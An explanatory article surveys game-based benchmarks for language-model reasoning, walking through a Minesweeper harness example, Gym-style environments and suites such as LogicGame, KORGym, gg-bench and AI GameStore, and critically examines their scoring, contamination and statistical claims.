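# Game-based benchmarks for language-model reasoning: how they are designed and how the main suites compare

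## What a game-based test of reasoning is

A game-based test of reasoning measures how well a language model thinks through a problem by having it play a game. Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers, whereas a game gives the model a position from which it must choose a move. The games range from logic puzzles with a single answer, such as sudoku, to long matches of chess or bargaining against a program, a person or another model. Researchers usually combine several games into a suite with shared code and report a model's results across all of them.

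### How a model plays

A program called the environment stores the state of the game, which is everything that is true of the game at that moment. It shows the model an observation, which describes the state, or the part of it a player may see, in text or an image. The model replies with a move, and the environment checks the move, updates the state and awards any points. One exchange is a turn, and a complete game is an episode. In a single-turn test the model writes its whole solution at once, while in a multi-turn test it sees the result of each move before making the next.

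*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward, task instructions and observations. "Partially observable" means that the player does not see the whole state. In Minesweeper, for example, the positions of the mines are part of the state, but the player can't see them. By contrast, the player sees everything in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

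The harness is the code that connects the model to the environment. It writes the prompt (the text that the model reads), keeps the history of moves and extracts the next move from the model's reply.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses Minesweeper on a 6×6 board with three mines. The prompt below is a condensed version of the paper's, and the board and replies are invented.

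```
This is Minesweeper on a 6 by 6 board with 3 mines.
  ?    unopened cell
  .    open cell with no mine around it
  1-8  open cell; how many of the cells around it are mines
  *    opened mine: the game is lost
Choose one unopened cell per turn. A blank cell also opens
the blank area it belongs to and the numbers at its edge.
To win, open every cell that has no mine.
Reason first, then give one move as (row, column).
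```

      1 2 3 4 5 6
  1   ? ? ? ? ? ?
  2   ? ? ? ? ? ?
  3   ? ? ? ? ? ?
  4   ? ? ? ? ? ?
  5   ? ? ? ? ? ?
  6   ? ? ? ? ? ?
```

On the first turn, the model replies, "Nothing to go on yet, so I start near the middle: (3, 3)." The cell is blank, and the environment opens 31 cells at once.

```
      1 2 3 4 5 6
  1   . . . 1 ? ?
  2   . . . 1 2 ?
  3   . . . . 1 1
  4   1 1 . . . .
  5   ? 1 . . . .
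  6   ? 1 . . . .
```

The harness sends a second prompt with the rules, the move already made and this board. The model can now deduce a safe move: "The 1 at (1, 4) touches one unopened cell, (1, 5), so that is a mine. The 1 at (3, 6) touches one unopened cell, (2, 6), so that is also a mine. The 2 at (2, 5) touches both of these mines, so (1, 6) is safe. My move is (1, 6)."

```
      1 2 3 4 5 6
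  1   . . . 1 ? 2
  2   . . . 1 2 ?
  3   . . . . 1 1
  4   1 1 . . . .
  5   ? 1 . . . .
  6   ? 1 . . . .
```

On the third turn it replies, "The 1 at (4, 1) touches one unopened cell, so (5, 1) is the third mine. That leaves (6, 1) as the last safe cell."

```
      1 2 3 4 5 6
  1   . . . 1 ? 2
  2   . . . 1 2 ?
  3   . . . . 1 1
  4   1 1 . . . .
  5   ? 1 . . . .
  6   1 1 . . . .
```

All 33 safe cells are open, so the episode ends. Jiang and colleagues gave 10 points for a win and 0 for anything else.

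### Why researchers use games

A game requires little judgement from the tester. Its rules fit in a prompt, and the tester can choose or invent games that need no knowledge beyond those rules. *LogicGame* (Gui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents puzzles that a player can solve from the stated rules alone, so a missing fact cannot explain a failure.

A program can also do the marking. This program, called a verifier, checks whether a move is legal and an answer correct. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) required automatic checking for every task in *Reasoning Gym*. Conversation has no equally convenient check. In *LMRL Gym*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2023) had a second language model play the customer so that a model could practise selling cars, and they warned that the simulated customer's replies might differ greatly from what a human buyer would say.

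A third attraction of games is that they can supply fresh instances. A model may have seen a published test and its answers during training, which is called contamination. Procedural generation, which means creating game instances by program, partly avoids this problem because a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices, gives a new board. Memorisation is still possible in small games, although Stojanovski and colleagues write that procedural generation removes this worry because no two instances are identical. In Minesweeper, three mines can be placed on a 6×6 board in only 7,140 ways, so a long training run could include most of them, whereas ten mines on the usual 9×9 beginner's board allow almost 1.9 trillion layouts. A model may also have read a great deal about Minesweeper even if it has never seen a particular board.

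Games also let researchers compare a model's score with that of a strong program or a person. Some games have a solver, a program that plays perfectly or very strongly. In Wordle, the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, and Abdulhai and colleagues took away one point for each wrong guess. Their scripted player averaged −1.94, or about two wrong guesses per word, and they treated that score as a rough upper limit for the models. For a human comparison, *Assessing Logical Puzzle Solving in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2023) reports that people solved 89 of 100 small Minesweeper boards.

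### What goes into a single score

To win the board above, a model has to understand the rules, read the grid, keep track of what has changed, draw the right conclusions and write its move in the expected form. Other games also require searching several moves ahead or remembering what an opponent did ten turns ago. A mistake in any of these can lead to the same score of 0.

A model can reason perfectly and still make the wrong moves because it writes the column before the row. On the second turn it means (1, 6) but opens (6, 1), which happens to be safe. On the third turn it still means (1, 6) but writes (6, 1) again, a cell that is already open. A player can also win by luck without reasoning. After the opening move, one who clicks blindly on the five remaining cells still wins one time in ten.

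Li and colleagues tested whether models could read the board separately from how well they played. They first asked two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to name the symbol at a given position. The better version was right 67% of the time when the board was given as a table and 90% when it was given as a list of coordinates with an example added. Neither version got beyond 37% when counting the neighbours that showed a given symbol. The models then played on 5×5 boards with four mines. About 83% of the moves by the stronger GPT-4 were valid, but it solved none of its ten boards. The researchers read samples of its reasoning and found the logic accurate and coherent in 12% of them with the table and 26% with the coordinate list.

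The models could make legal moves without reasoning soundly, which could not have been seen from the win rate alone. Ten boards is a small sample, though, and the human players used the ordinary graphical version of the game while the models read text, so some of the gap between 89% and zero comes from the difference in how they read the board. The models' scores are also out of date. On the Minesweeper game in *KORGym* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which uses its own scoring, OpenAI's later model o1 scored 0.741 and GPT-4o scored 0.027.

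The same mixture affects games between players. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cautions that its rankings reflect a grasp of the rules and format as well as skill at the game. Some reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of thought before answering) gave away their own cards or secret roles during play, which can lose a game even when the model's strategy is good.

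### A game as a training ground

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a program through trial and reward. The program acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The learning algorithm tries to maximise the average total reward per episode, with later rewards counting for less. This total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at turn t and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a win worth 10 points on the third turn adds about 9 to the total counted from the first turn. In one common method, the language model plays the same board many times, and the algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that moves from the better episodes become more likely. The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which moves earned a reward that often arrives only at the end. This training doesn't require solutions written by people, but it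 does require an environment that can restart, accept moves and return rewards automatically, quickly and many thousands of times. Researchers call such an environment RL-ready, and a well-built game test already meets most of these requirements.

Jiang and colleagues used their Minesweeper game both to test models and to train them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, won 4.5% of games at the first attempt before training and 48.8% after training with one standard method. The trained model had practised on boards of the same size with the same number of mines, so its score measures something different from the untrained model's. Anyone comparing two models on a game therefore needs to know which of them has trained on it.

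### From Gym to the language-model suites

The loop of observation, move and reward is older than language models, and its usual form in code comes from Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*. Their toolkit gave Atari games, the board game Go and simulated robots the same two commands. `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. `step` takes a move and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal that the episode is over. In simplified form:

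```
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    move = model(observation)
    observation, reward, done = env.step(move)
```

This convention lets a researcher change the game while leaving the learning program almost unchanged. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor to Gym and relates its commands to the theory. Given a state s and an action a, `step` draws a new state s′ from T(s, a), then returns an observation drawn from O(s′) and the reward R(s, a, s′). Gymnasium also splits the old "over" signal into termination, which means the game reached a result, and truncation, which means time ran out. For example, a Minesweeper game is terminated if the player opens a mine but truncated if the player reaches a turn limit, even if both score 0.

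In TextWorld, a toolkit for text games, and ALFWorld, a household game derived from it, the player reads a description of a room and answers with a command, such as to go to a desk or pick up a mug. Liu and colleagues thought earlier text games were too confining for language models, partly because they limited players to a fixed list of actions. Their own benchmark, AgentBench, appeared in 2023. LMRL Gym, which pairs eight tasks with reinforcement learning methods, and clembench, a set of five two-player text games, appeared the same year. Later collections are much larger, and many are meant mainly for training. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments, all with automatic checking.

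Seven suites from these years cover most of the ways to build such a test.

- LogicGame consists of rule-based puzzles that the model answers in a single turn, and a program checks the steps as well as the answer.
- AgentBench has eight multi-turn environments, three of them games and the others tasks with computers, databases and websites.
- GameArena, which Hu and colleagues released in 2024, has people play three games live with a model.
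- TextArena started with more than 57 text games, most of them for two or more players, and ranks models by their matches against one another and against people.
- Reasoning Gym offers more than 100 generators of puzzles and problems, each with a verifier and adjustable difficulty.
- SPIN-Bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2025, combines formal planning problems with games of cooperation, competition and open negotiation, as Shi and colleagues describe it.
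- KORGym has 51 games, nine of them with images, and a common set of commands for testing and training.

They differ because their builders answered the same practical questions in different ways. A builder has to choose the games and decide whether the model answers in one turn or many, how the harness shows the board and handles illegal moves, and what information the model keeps between turns. The builder also has to set the difficulty, choose the opponents, and decide how to score play, how many episodes to run, and whether to also use the same games for training.

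## Choosing the games: familiar, altered or newly invented

A benchmark designer can start from an ability and look for games that a player can't win without it. Epoch AI's recent *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether a model gets better with practice. Epoch AI chose a wilderness board game with 21 objectives because models are unlikely to have memorised something so obscure, because it consists almost entirely of cards and so needs little spatial reasoning, and because one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then made a huge jump in score with the help of a single card, which let it skip much of the fatigue management and route planning that Epoch AI hoped to measure. The best human player had used the same card, and Epoch AI banned it in September 2026. Frontier models now beat the median human on average and occasionally match the best.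 The episode suggests that it is risky to infer from the rules alone which ability a game needs, because a strong player may find a way to do well without it.

Familiar games such as chess and sudoku come with strong programs, human records and well-tested rules, but models' training data includes a great deal about them. An altered game keeps some of those advantages and makes memorised play less useful. An invented game, if it is really new, cannot be played from memorised examples, but it may be broken or trivial.

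### Familiar games and contamination

Fresh instances stop a model from recalling the exact position, but it may still have read a lot about the game's strategy. *LLM CHESS* (2025) ranked over 50 models by having them play chess against an opponent that moves at random, and argues that live play reduces memorisation. Live play does prevent a model from memorising a fixed set of answers, but the model's skill could still be limited to the kinds of position it has read about.

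Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested for memorization with 1,500 positions. A third were openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For another third, they played twenty random legal moves from the starting position and discarded any positions found in the database. For the rest, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, which gives legal positions that would almost never arise in a real game. The chess program Stockfish measured how much each of the model's moves worsened its position, in hundredths of a pawn, and an illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000.

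| Positions | Illegal moves, Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After twenty random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Scattered pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Move quality fell in the same order, but Pleiss and colleagues rightly treat the illegal moves as stronger evidence. An unfamiliar position may be harder to play well, whereas the rules for moving a bishop are the same in every position. The rules can still be harder to apply in some positions. In a scattered position, for instance, the player to move may already be in check, which makes most moves illegal. Some of Claude's errors also had nothing to do with chess, since 14.4% of its answers across all positions could not be read as moves.

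Both models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, also played with moderate reasoning, and its average loss in scattered positions fell by 65% to 299, about a knight per move. In the openings it lost only 12. Pleiss and colleagues found that each thousand tokens of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions, and they conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. That conclusion seems too strong to me, because the largest absolute gain came in the scattered positions, where there was least to remember. The study also had no people play the same positions, which would have shown how much harder the unfamiliar ones are.

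### Altered games

A scattered chess position alters the start of the game but keeps the usual rules. A builder can also change the rules, the board or the appearance. Ying, Truong and colleagues (*AI GameStore*, 2026) rebuilt 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam. They gave a description of each game to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote a new version in code. Test scripts caught bugs, and then a person played the game and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about 30 minutes a game. They published ten games and kept 90 private.

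Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models that can read images played the same games, which paused every second to let them think. The three best models averaged between 7 and 9% of the median human score (a geometric mean, so very low scores pull it down heavily). On 30 to 40% of games, the models made almost no progress. They did about as badly on games with little time pressure, so slow reactions don't explain much of the gap. The harness and the model version may matter more. On the ten public games, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.9% of the human level, while the later Opus 4.6, working through the coding tool Claude Code, scored 12.5%.

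An adapted game has to be new but stay close enough to the original to be a good game. Ying and colleagues asked 25 people to compare adaptations with clips of their source games. The mechanics scored 86 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 17 for unrelated games. This is good evidence that the adaptations work, but the similarity also means that anything a model or human player knows about the original is likely to help. The researchers accept that no benchmark can rule out this transfer of knowledge.

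### KORGym's attempt to separate reasoning from knowledge

KORGym takes its approach from an earlier benchmark, KOR-Bench, which introduced the term "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning". A task is knowledge-orthogonal if the rules in the prompt are enough to reach the answer and background knowledge adds almost nothing. Let P(R) be how strongly the rules alone support the right answer, P(K) how strongly knowledge alone does, and P(R, K) the two together. The definition requires P(R, K) ≈ P(R) ≫ P(K), and it expresses the influence of knowledge as

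β = (P(R, K) − P(R)) / P(R)

which must not be more than slightly above zero. Treating these quantities as success rates, a model that solved 50% of puzzles from the rules alone and 51% with its knowledge would have a β of 0.02. If old habits dragged it down to 40%, as they might after a change to how the knight moves, β would be −0.2.

Nobody can remove a model's knowledge to measure P(R), and *KORGym* gives no value of β for its games. P(K) is easier to estimate, by withholding the rules and seeing whether the model still plays well. Models could probably play many of the games well without the rules, including Sudoku, Tetris, 2048, Wordle and Minesweeper, and the crossword requires general knowledge by design. ByteDance, which helped to build the suite, had also trained one of the tested models, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, on mazes and Sudoku, among other things. Doubao came second on both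 among the 18 models with published scores for each game.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tests rule-following more strictly by stating each game's rules in a formal logic language. The four models it compares have to work out what follows from those rules, so a model can score well without being good at the game.

KORGym's 51 games fall into six "reasoning dimensions". Nineteen language models played the text games, and eight vision-language models played the nine games with images. The scores below are scaled between the weakest and strongest models' results on each game, so o3-mini's score of 79 does not mean that it solved 79% of the puzzles.

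| Dimension | Games | Examples | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and logical | 11 | Sudoku, shortest route | 79 | 93 | 8 |
| Control and interaction | 10 | Snake, Minesweeper | 77 | 63 | 12 |
| Puzzle (mostly words) | 6 | Wordle, anagrams | 81 | 94 | 25 |
| Spatial and geometric | 10 | Mazes, Sokoban | 94 | 59 | 11 |
| Strategic | 5 | 2048, Spider Solitaire | 76 | 84 | 53 |
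| Multimodal | 9 | Jigsaws, Sokoban as an image | – | – | – |
| Average of the five text dimensions | | | 82 | 79 | 22 |

The paper's results table has the first three headings in a different order. Applying the paper's scoring formula to its game-by-game results gives the order above, so the printed headings appear to be mixed up. The scores date from May 2025 and are now out of date. The large gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones was typical of the time.

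Six games exist in both text and image versions, which helps to separate reading the board from reasoning about it. On average, the models did better with text. Some closed models did better with images, and *KORGym* suggests that this reflects stronger visual reasoning, but the samples are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 65% of its Wordle games in text (13 of 20) and 85% with images (17 of 20), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its fall from 76% in text to 2% with images on Square Addition, where the player works out the values of symbols and adds up columns, is too large to be due to chance.

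*KORGym* used GPT-4o to sort models' answers to selected games into four styles of reasoning: writing code, using mathematics, applying a known algorithm and reasoning in ordinary language. When the researchers forbade one style at a time in the prompt, average scores rose, although banning mathematics left most models no better or worse. The paper attributes the rise to models relying too heavily on methods common in their training data.

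The evidence for that explanation is weak. The experiment covers only some of the games, and the paper reports no margin of error for the changes. It also has no control prompt with a neutral extra instruction, so the models may have improved because the new wording made them more careful. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of models such as o3-mini, so nobody outside the company can confirm that they obeyed the ban. The paper also finds that models with longer responses score higher up to a point, but the models that write most are also the ones trained to reason, so their training may explain the higher scores.

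### Games written by a model

*The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for one another, notes that model-written problems may have wrong answers, missing conditions or ambiguous wording, and that researchers therefore tend to use them for training rather than testing. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), however, used model-written games for testing in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*. Their benchmark, gg-bench, is based on the observation that a model can write a game that it cannot play well.

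OpenAI's o1 was asked to write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games. The prompt asked for games that are short, simple to code, free of draws, reliably won by the better player, and unlike Go, Nim, tic-tac-toe or chess. The same model then coded each game as a Gym environment with a list of legal moves. Generating the rulebooks and code cost $1,162 in total.

Next they trained an agent for each game by self-play, in which the agent learns by playing against earlier versions of itself. They filtered out games that crashed, ran past 100 moves or needed too much computation. To make sure that a player could win, they saved each agent at four stages of training and had every pair of versions play six matches. They kept a game only if one version won more than 80% of its matches against another, and the losing version became the opponent for the language models. This left 126 games.

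Each model played every game 30 times. Four ordinary models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won between 7% and 10% of their matches. The reasoning models o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1 won 31%, 33% and 36%. Part of this gap comes from the prompt, which told every model to reply with only the number of its move. This kept the ordinary models from working through a move in writing, which the reasoning models could still do before replying. The top scorer, o1, had also written the games, though its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is within the margin of error.

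Verma and colleagues checked ten of the games by hand and found that the code matched the rules in all ten, but with so small a sample, up to about a quarter of the full set could still be faulty. They also ran a plagiarism detector to compare the games' code with each other and found only modest overlap. This shows that the games are varied, but not that they are new.

Some of the games are old ones under new names. In Light Out Duel, players take turns to switch off one light or two neighbouring lights in a row of seven, and whoever switches off the last one wins. This is Kayles, which mathematicians solved long ago. The first player can win by switching off the middle light and then mirroring every move. In Reach 27, players take turns to add a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 27 wins. The first player can win by saying 7 and then answering every number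 x with 10 − x, which brings the total to 17 and then 27. Finding these strategies takes reasoning, so a solved game can still be a fair test for a model that hasn't recognised it.

In Divide and Conquer, a worse case, players take turns dividing a shared number by one of its prime factors, and whoever reaches 1 wins. If those are the full rules, the players' choices can't affect who wins, because every move removes exactly one prime factor. A game starting from 60, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, always lasts four moves, so the second player wins. The game was among the ten that passed the check by hand because its code matches its rules.

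The test for a beatable opponent can't reliably filter out such games either. If all four versions of an agent were equally good and every match were a coin toss, at least one of the six pairs would still produce a score of 5–1 or 6–0 about 77% of the time, and the game would stay in the benchmark. Some of the benchmark's score is probably noise, but most of the 126 games can't be decided by chance, or reasoning models would not have won four times as often as the others.

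*KORGym* argues that gg-bench depends too heavily on the ability of the model that writes the games, and that it lacks robustness both in how faithfully the games play and in its support for reinforcement learning. It gives no measurements to support these criticisms, but the first is fair. When Verma and colleagues repeated the process with GPT-4o, only 10 of 1,000 games were kept, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe. They conclude instead that better models will write better games and so keep the benchmark hard, but comparing two models is weak evidence for this. The criticism about reinforcement learning is harder to understand, since every game in gg-bench is a Gym environment in which an agent has already trained.

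Newer projects keep more control over what the games contain. In AI GameStore, people edit the games, which takes half an hour per game and would probably catch any in which choices don't matter. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its games from sets, sequences, trees and graphs, with no story or familiar name for a model to recognise. It sorts them by type of inference: deducing what follows from rules, inferring a rule from examples, or finding the best explanation for what the player has seen.

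### Whether skill labels mean anything

KORGym's six dimensions and the ten "soft skills" that TextArena attaches to its games are their builders' own judgements. They let readers turn a list of scores into a profile of a model's abilities, but their boundaries can be loose. *KORGym* lists Tower of Hanoi and two other games as mathematical in one place and as control games in another. Its "multimodal reasoning" category describes the form of the input, and six of the nine games in it are image versions of text games from other dimensions. The mixed-up headings also affect one of the paper's conclusions. It credits reinforcement learning with lifting Doubao above o1 and o3-mini in puzzle reasoning, with a score of 84, but that score appears to belong to mathematics. Doubao scored 74 on the word puzzles, behind both models.

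If the dimensions were separate skills, models should differ in their profiles as well as in their overall level. *KORGym* looked for patterns with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of scores varies most. One direction accounted for 91.9% of the variation and the next for 4.3%. The paper sorts the models into four clusters and describes these as behavioural patterns, such as the similarity between o1 and o3-mini. But the clusters are very nearly bands of overall score:

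| Cluster | Average scores |
|---|---|
| o3-mini and o1 | 73–82 |
| Five other reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60–79 |
| Five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 | 28–42 |
| Seven models, including GPT-4o | 8–26 |

The simplest explanation is that some models were better than others at nearly everything. Models may also have different strengths, such as o3-mini's lead on spatial games, but a sample ranging from a small open model to the best model of the time will mostly show differences in overall ability. Comparing models with similar average scores would be a better way to find those strengths.

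A label is also better supported if raters who work separately from written definitions give the game the same one. Scores on "planning" games should agree with outside tests of planning, and more closely than with tests of memory. Ying and colleagues provided some of this evidence. Three of them independently rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their agreement was 0.81 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though it dropped to 0.56 for the least reliable ability. The team also compared the models' rankings on six abilities with rankings from established tests, and found correlations from 0.66 for learning how an unfamiliar world works to 0.90 for physical reasoning.

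With only seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the correlations for memory and world-model learning are lower. The overall ranking also correlated at 0.94 with a general index of model ability, so a planning score could match a planning test simply because strong models do well on both. The study doesn't report whether the planning score matches a memory test less closely.

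Changing one demand at a time would give clearer evidence. In one of the AI GameStore games, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a platform. A player proposed a variant in which the cat hunts the mouse but sees only what is in its line of sight, so the mouse has to consider what the cat knows. If "social reasoning" is a separate skill, the models that score low on it should see their game scores fall the most between the first version and the second. Ying and colleagues had people invent 30 such variants but did not test the models on them.

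## One turn or many

In Mastermind, a player tries to find a hidden code. After each guess, the player learns how many symbols are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the code. A tester can run the game as either a single-turn or a multi-turn test, which makes the two formats easy to compare.

Suppose the secret is a two-digit code made from the digits 1 to 4, with repeats allowed, which gives 16 possibilities. The single-turn version gives the model two guesses, 12 and 31, each with one correct digit in the wrong place and none in the right place. The first clue leaves only 23, 24, 31 and 41, and the second leaves only 23. A model that answers 23 has reasoned correctly from guesses that someone else chose.

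In the multi-turn version, the prompt contains only the rules. If the model opens with 12 and gets the same reply as before, it has to determine which four codes remain and then choose a guess that distinguishes them. The guess 31 would produce a different reply for each of the four codes, whereas 11 would always leave two codes. The model also has to identify when only one code is left.

*MastermindEval* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both versions, using codes of four symbols in six colours. For the single-turn version, a standard algorithm chose the guesses and stopped once only one code was possible. GPT-4o found the code in 33% of games but only 3% of single-turn puzzles, while the reasoning model o3-mini found it in 86% of games and 99% of single-turn puzzles. Since o3-mini almost always deduced the code from good clues, its failures in play probably came from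 its choice of guesses. GPT-4o rarely deduced the code from such clues, but in play it had several chances to name it. A multi-turn version can therefore be easier or harder than a single-turn version of the same puzzle, depending on the model's weaknesses.

### How errors add up

A player who is right on 99% of moves gets through 100 moves without a mistake 0.99^100 = 37% of the time. A player who is right on 99.9% of moves does so 90% of the time, so a long puzzle can turn a small difference in accuracy per move into a large difference in score. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. Seven discs take at least 127 moves, which the 99% player completes without a mistake 28% of the time.

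This arithmetic assumes that every move is equally likely to be wrong. If a player makes no mistakes on half the boards and gets 98% of moves right on the other half, the average is still 99%, but the chance of making 100 moves without a mistake rises to 57%. A model may also have memorised the whole sequence. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gives this risk as a reason to make models play Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, in an environment that blocks illegal moves and returns the new position.

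Feedback helps only if a player can recover from mistakes. Opening a mine ends a game of Minesweeper, and a Sokoban box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Every move in Tower of Hanoi is reversible, although *SmartPlay* (2023) points out that a player may have to undo several moves to correct an error. Suppose each correct move advances a player one step and each mistake sets the player back one. A player who is right on 90% of moves gains 0.8 steps per move on average, so covering 100 steps takes about 125 moves. If a single mistake ended the game, the same player would complete 100 moves about once in 38,000 attempts.

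That calculation is generous because it assumes that the player notices the slip and is no more likely to make another. A reasoning model can also correct itself in a single-turn test by checking its work before it answers, but it gets no outside feedback that something has gone wrong.

### LogicGame: the whole solution in one reply

LogicGame contains 304 problems written by people, each in Chinese and English. In the 180 execution problems, the rules fix every step and the model carries them out, for example by editing a string or updating a board. The other 124 are planning problems, including sudoku, Minesweeper and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In these, the model has to find the steps itself, without seeing the result of any move.

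In one of LogicGame's execution problems, the model is given a 4×4 Reversi board and two moves, and must work out the final position. In Reversi, a player flips a line of opposing discs by enclosing it between two of their own. Each move in this problem flips only one disc, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-72B and Llama-3-8B all got the board wrong. In a multi-turn game, the environment would flip the discs and show the new board. LogicGame's execution problems therefore test whether a model can update the game state itself, which in multi-turn play it mostly needs to do only when looking ahead.

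Each type of problem has four levels, numbered 0 to 3, with more rules and more steps at each level. Because people wrote the levels by hand, a tester can't get a harder one by changing a parameter. The model replies in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, with one field for the answer and usually another for the steps. Gui and colleagues compute three scores from this:

- Answer accuracy is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly, and 0 otherwise.
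- Process accuracy is the percentage of the steps that matches the reference steps, comparing characters from left to right.
- The combined score is 1 only if both the answer and the steps match exactly.

In their example, the string is AABAABBCCCCBBAAAAC, and the model must add 1 point for each run of two or more As, 2 for Bs and 3 for Cs. The correct total is 10. A model answers 10 but leaves out the second AA from its steps, so it gets 1 for the answer, 0.83 for the process and 0 overall. The 0.83 comes from counting five correct steps out of six, which doesn't quite fit the definition by characters. The zero is fair because the steps the model lists add up to 9.

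The table gives the combined score, in percent, for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which came top in 2024, and for GPT-4o.

| Model and problems | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, execution, Chinese | 82 | 67 | 49 | 42 |
| o1-preview, execution, English | 71 | 58 | 49 | 51 |
| o1-preview, planning, Chinese | 65 | 58 | 35 | 32 |
| o1-preview, planning, English | 71 | 55 | 42 | 23 |
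| GPT-4o, execution, Chinese | 62 | 31 | 13 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, planning, Chinese | 52 | 23 | 10 | 6 |

On the Chinese execution problems, o1-preview fell from 37 correct out of 45 at level 0 to 19 out of 45 at level 3. The fall was smaller in English, and with so few problems at each level, a gap of a few points means little. Some of the drop after level 0 may also be due to the marking, because some level 0 problems require only the answer.

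#### A right answer by another route

Exact matching works for execution problems, where only one sequence of steps is possible, but a planning problem often has several possible sequences. Suppose a sudoku has two empty cells left and the player can fill them in either order. The reference solution writes R1C2=4 and then R3C1=7. A model that fills the same cells in the opposite order matches 6 of the 12 characters, position by position, and gets 50% for a correct solution. A model that follows the reference order but writes R3C1=8 matches 11 characters and gets 92% for a wrong one. Both answers get a combined score of 0.

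Gui and colleagues say that any valid solution counts in the planning problems, but their scoring contradicts this unless the prompt specifies the order of the steps. They added intermediate checkpoints to some problems, which may help. Their main results give only the combined score, so they don't show how many valid solutions were marked wrong for taking a different route. A program that replayed the model's steps and checked each one against the rules would accept any valid order.

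Exact matching also depends on the reference answer being correct. In one example from the paper's appendix, the player starts with four A blocks, four B blocks and three C blocks and combines them by fixed rules. The four steps shown leave 0 A, 0 B and 3 C blocks, plus two of a new kind, but the printed answer is 0, 3, 6 and 1. This example doesn't show that the test itself contains such errors, but if it does, any model that solves an affected problem correctly will be marked wrong.

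#### Worked examples in the prompt

Gui and colleagues also gave eight models one or two solved examples before the question. The examples usually improved process accuracy on execution problems, with the largest gains at level 0, but often reduced it on planning problems. They suggest that the examples distract models from the details of a planning problem, which is plausible. The gains on execution problems are hard to interpret because an example also shows the model how to write its steps, and the score depends on matching text.

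Later single-turn benchmarks test for other weaknesses. *HardcoreLogic* has more than 5,000 puzzles from ten games, altered to be harder, to include unusual elements or to have no solution, and it reports significant drops in performance for reasoning models. On the unsolvable puzzles, the model has to decide when to stop looking for a solution, as it does in multi-turn play.

### A benchmark of 474 games with hidden answers

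*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from June 2026, takes the opposite approach to LogicGame. The model receives the rules and has to ask for everything else. In the simplest example, the environment picks a number from 1 to 4, and the model can ask whether it is odd, whether it is greater than 2 or whether it equals a particular number. Asking the first two questions always identifies the number, while guessing one number at a time can take three. On each turn the model either asks a question or submits its final answer. A wrong answer, a reply in the wrong format or running out of turns ends the episode in failure.

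GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 generated ideas for more than 2,000 games. The researchers had models write the code within a fixed template and then removed games that were too easy, too hard or faulty. Each of the 474 remaining games hides a set, a sequence, a tree (a branching hierarchy) or a graph (a network of connected points). Each game has five difficulty levels, for a total of 2,370 instances.

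Four of the seven models also played two variations of the games. In one, the environment answers the model's second question falsely and corrects the answer on the next turn. In the other, it gives the model the answers to every legal question at the start, which effectively makes the games single-turn.

| Model | Solved in normal play | Turns per solved game | Solved after a corrected answer | Solved with all evidence given |
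|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 6.8 | 58% | 71% |
| Claude 4.5 | 74% | 12.9 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 6.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 7.9 | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45% | 13.6 | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 7.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Max | 44% | 10.1 | 36% | 46% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 solved almost the same share of games, but Claude took nearly twice as many turns, a difference that a single-turn test could not have shown.

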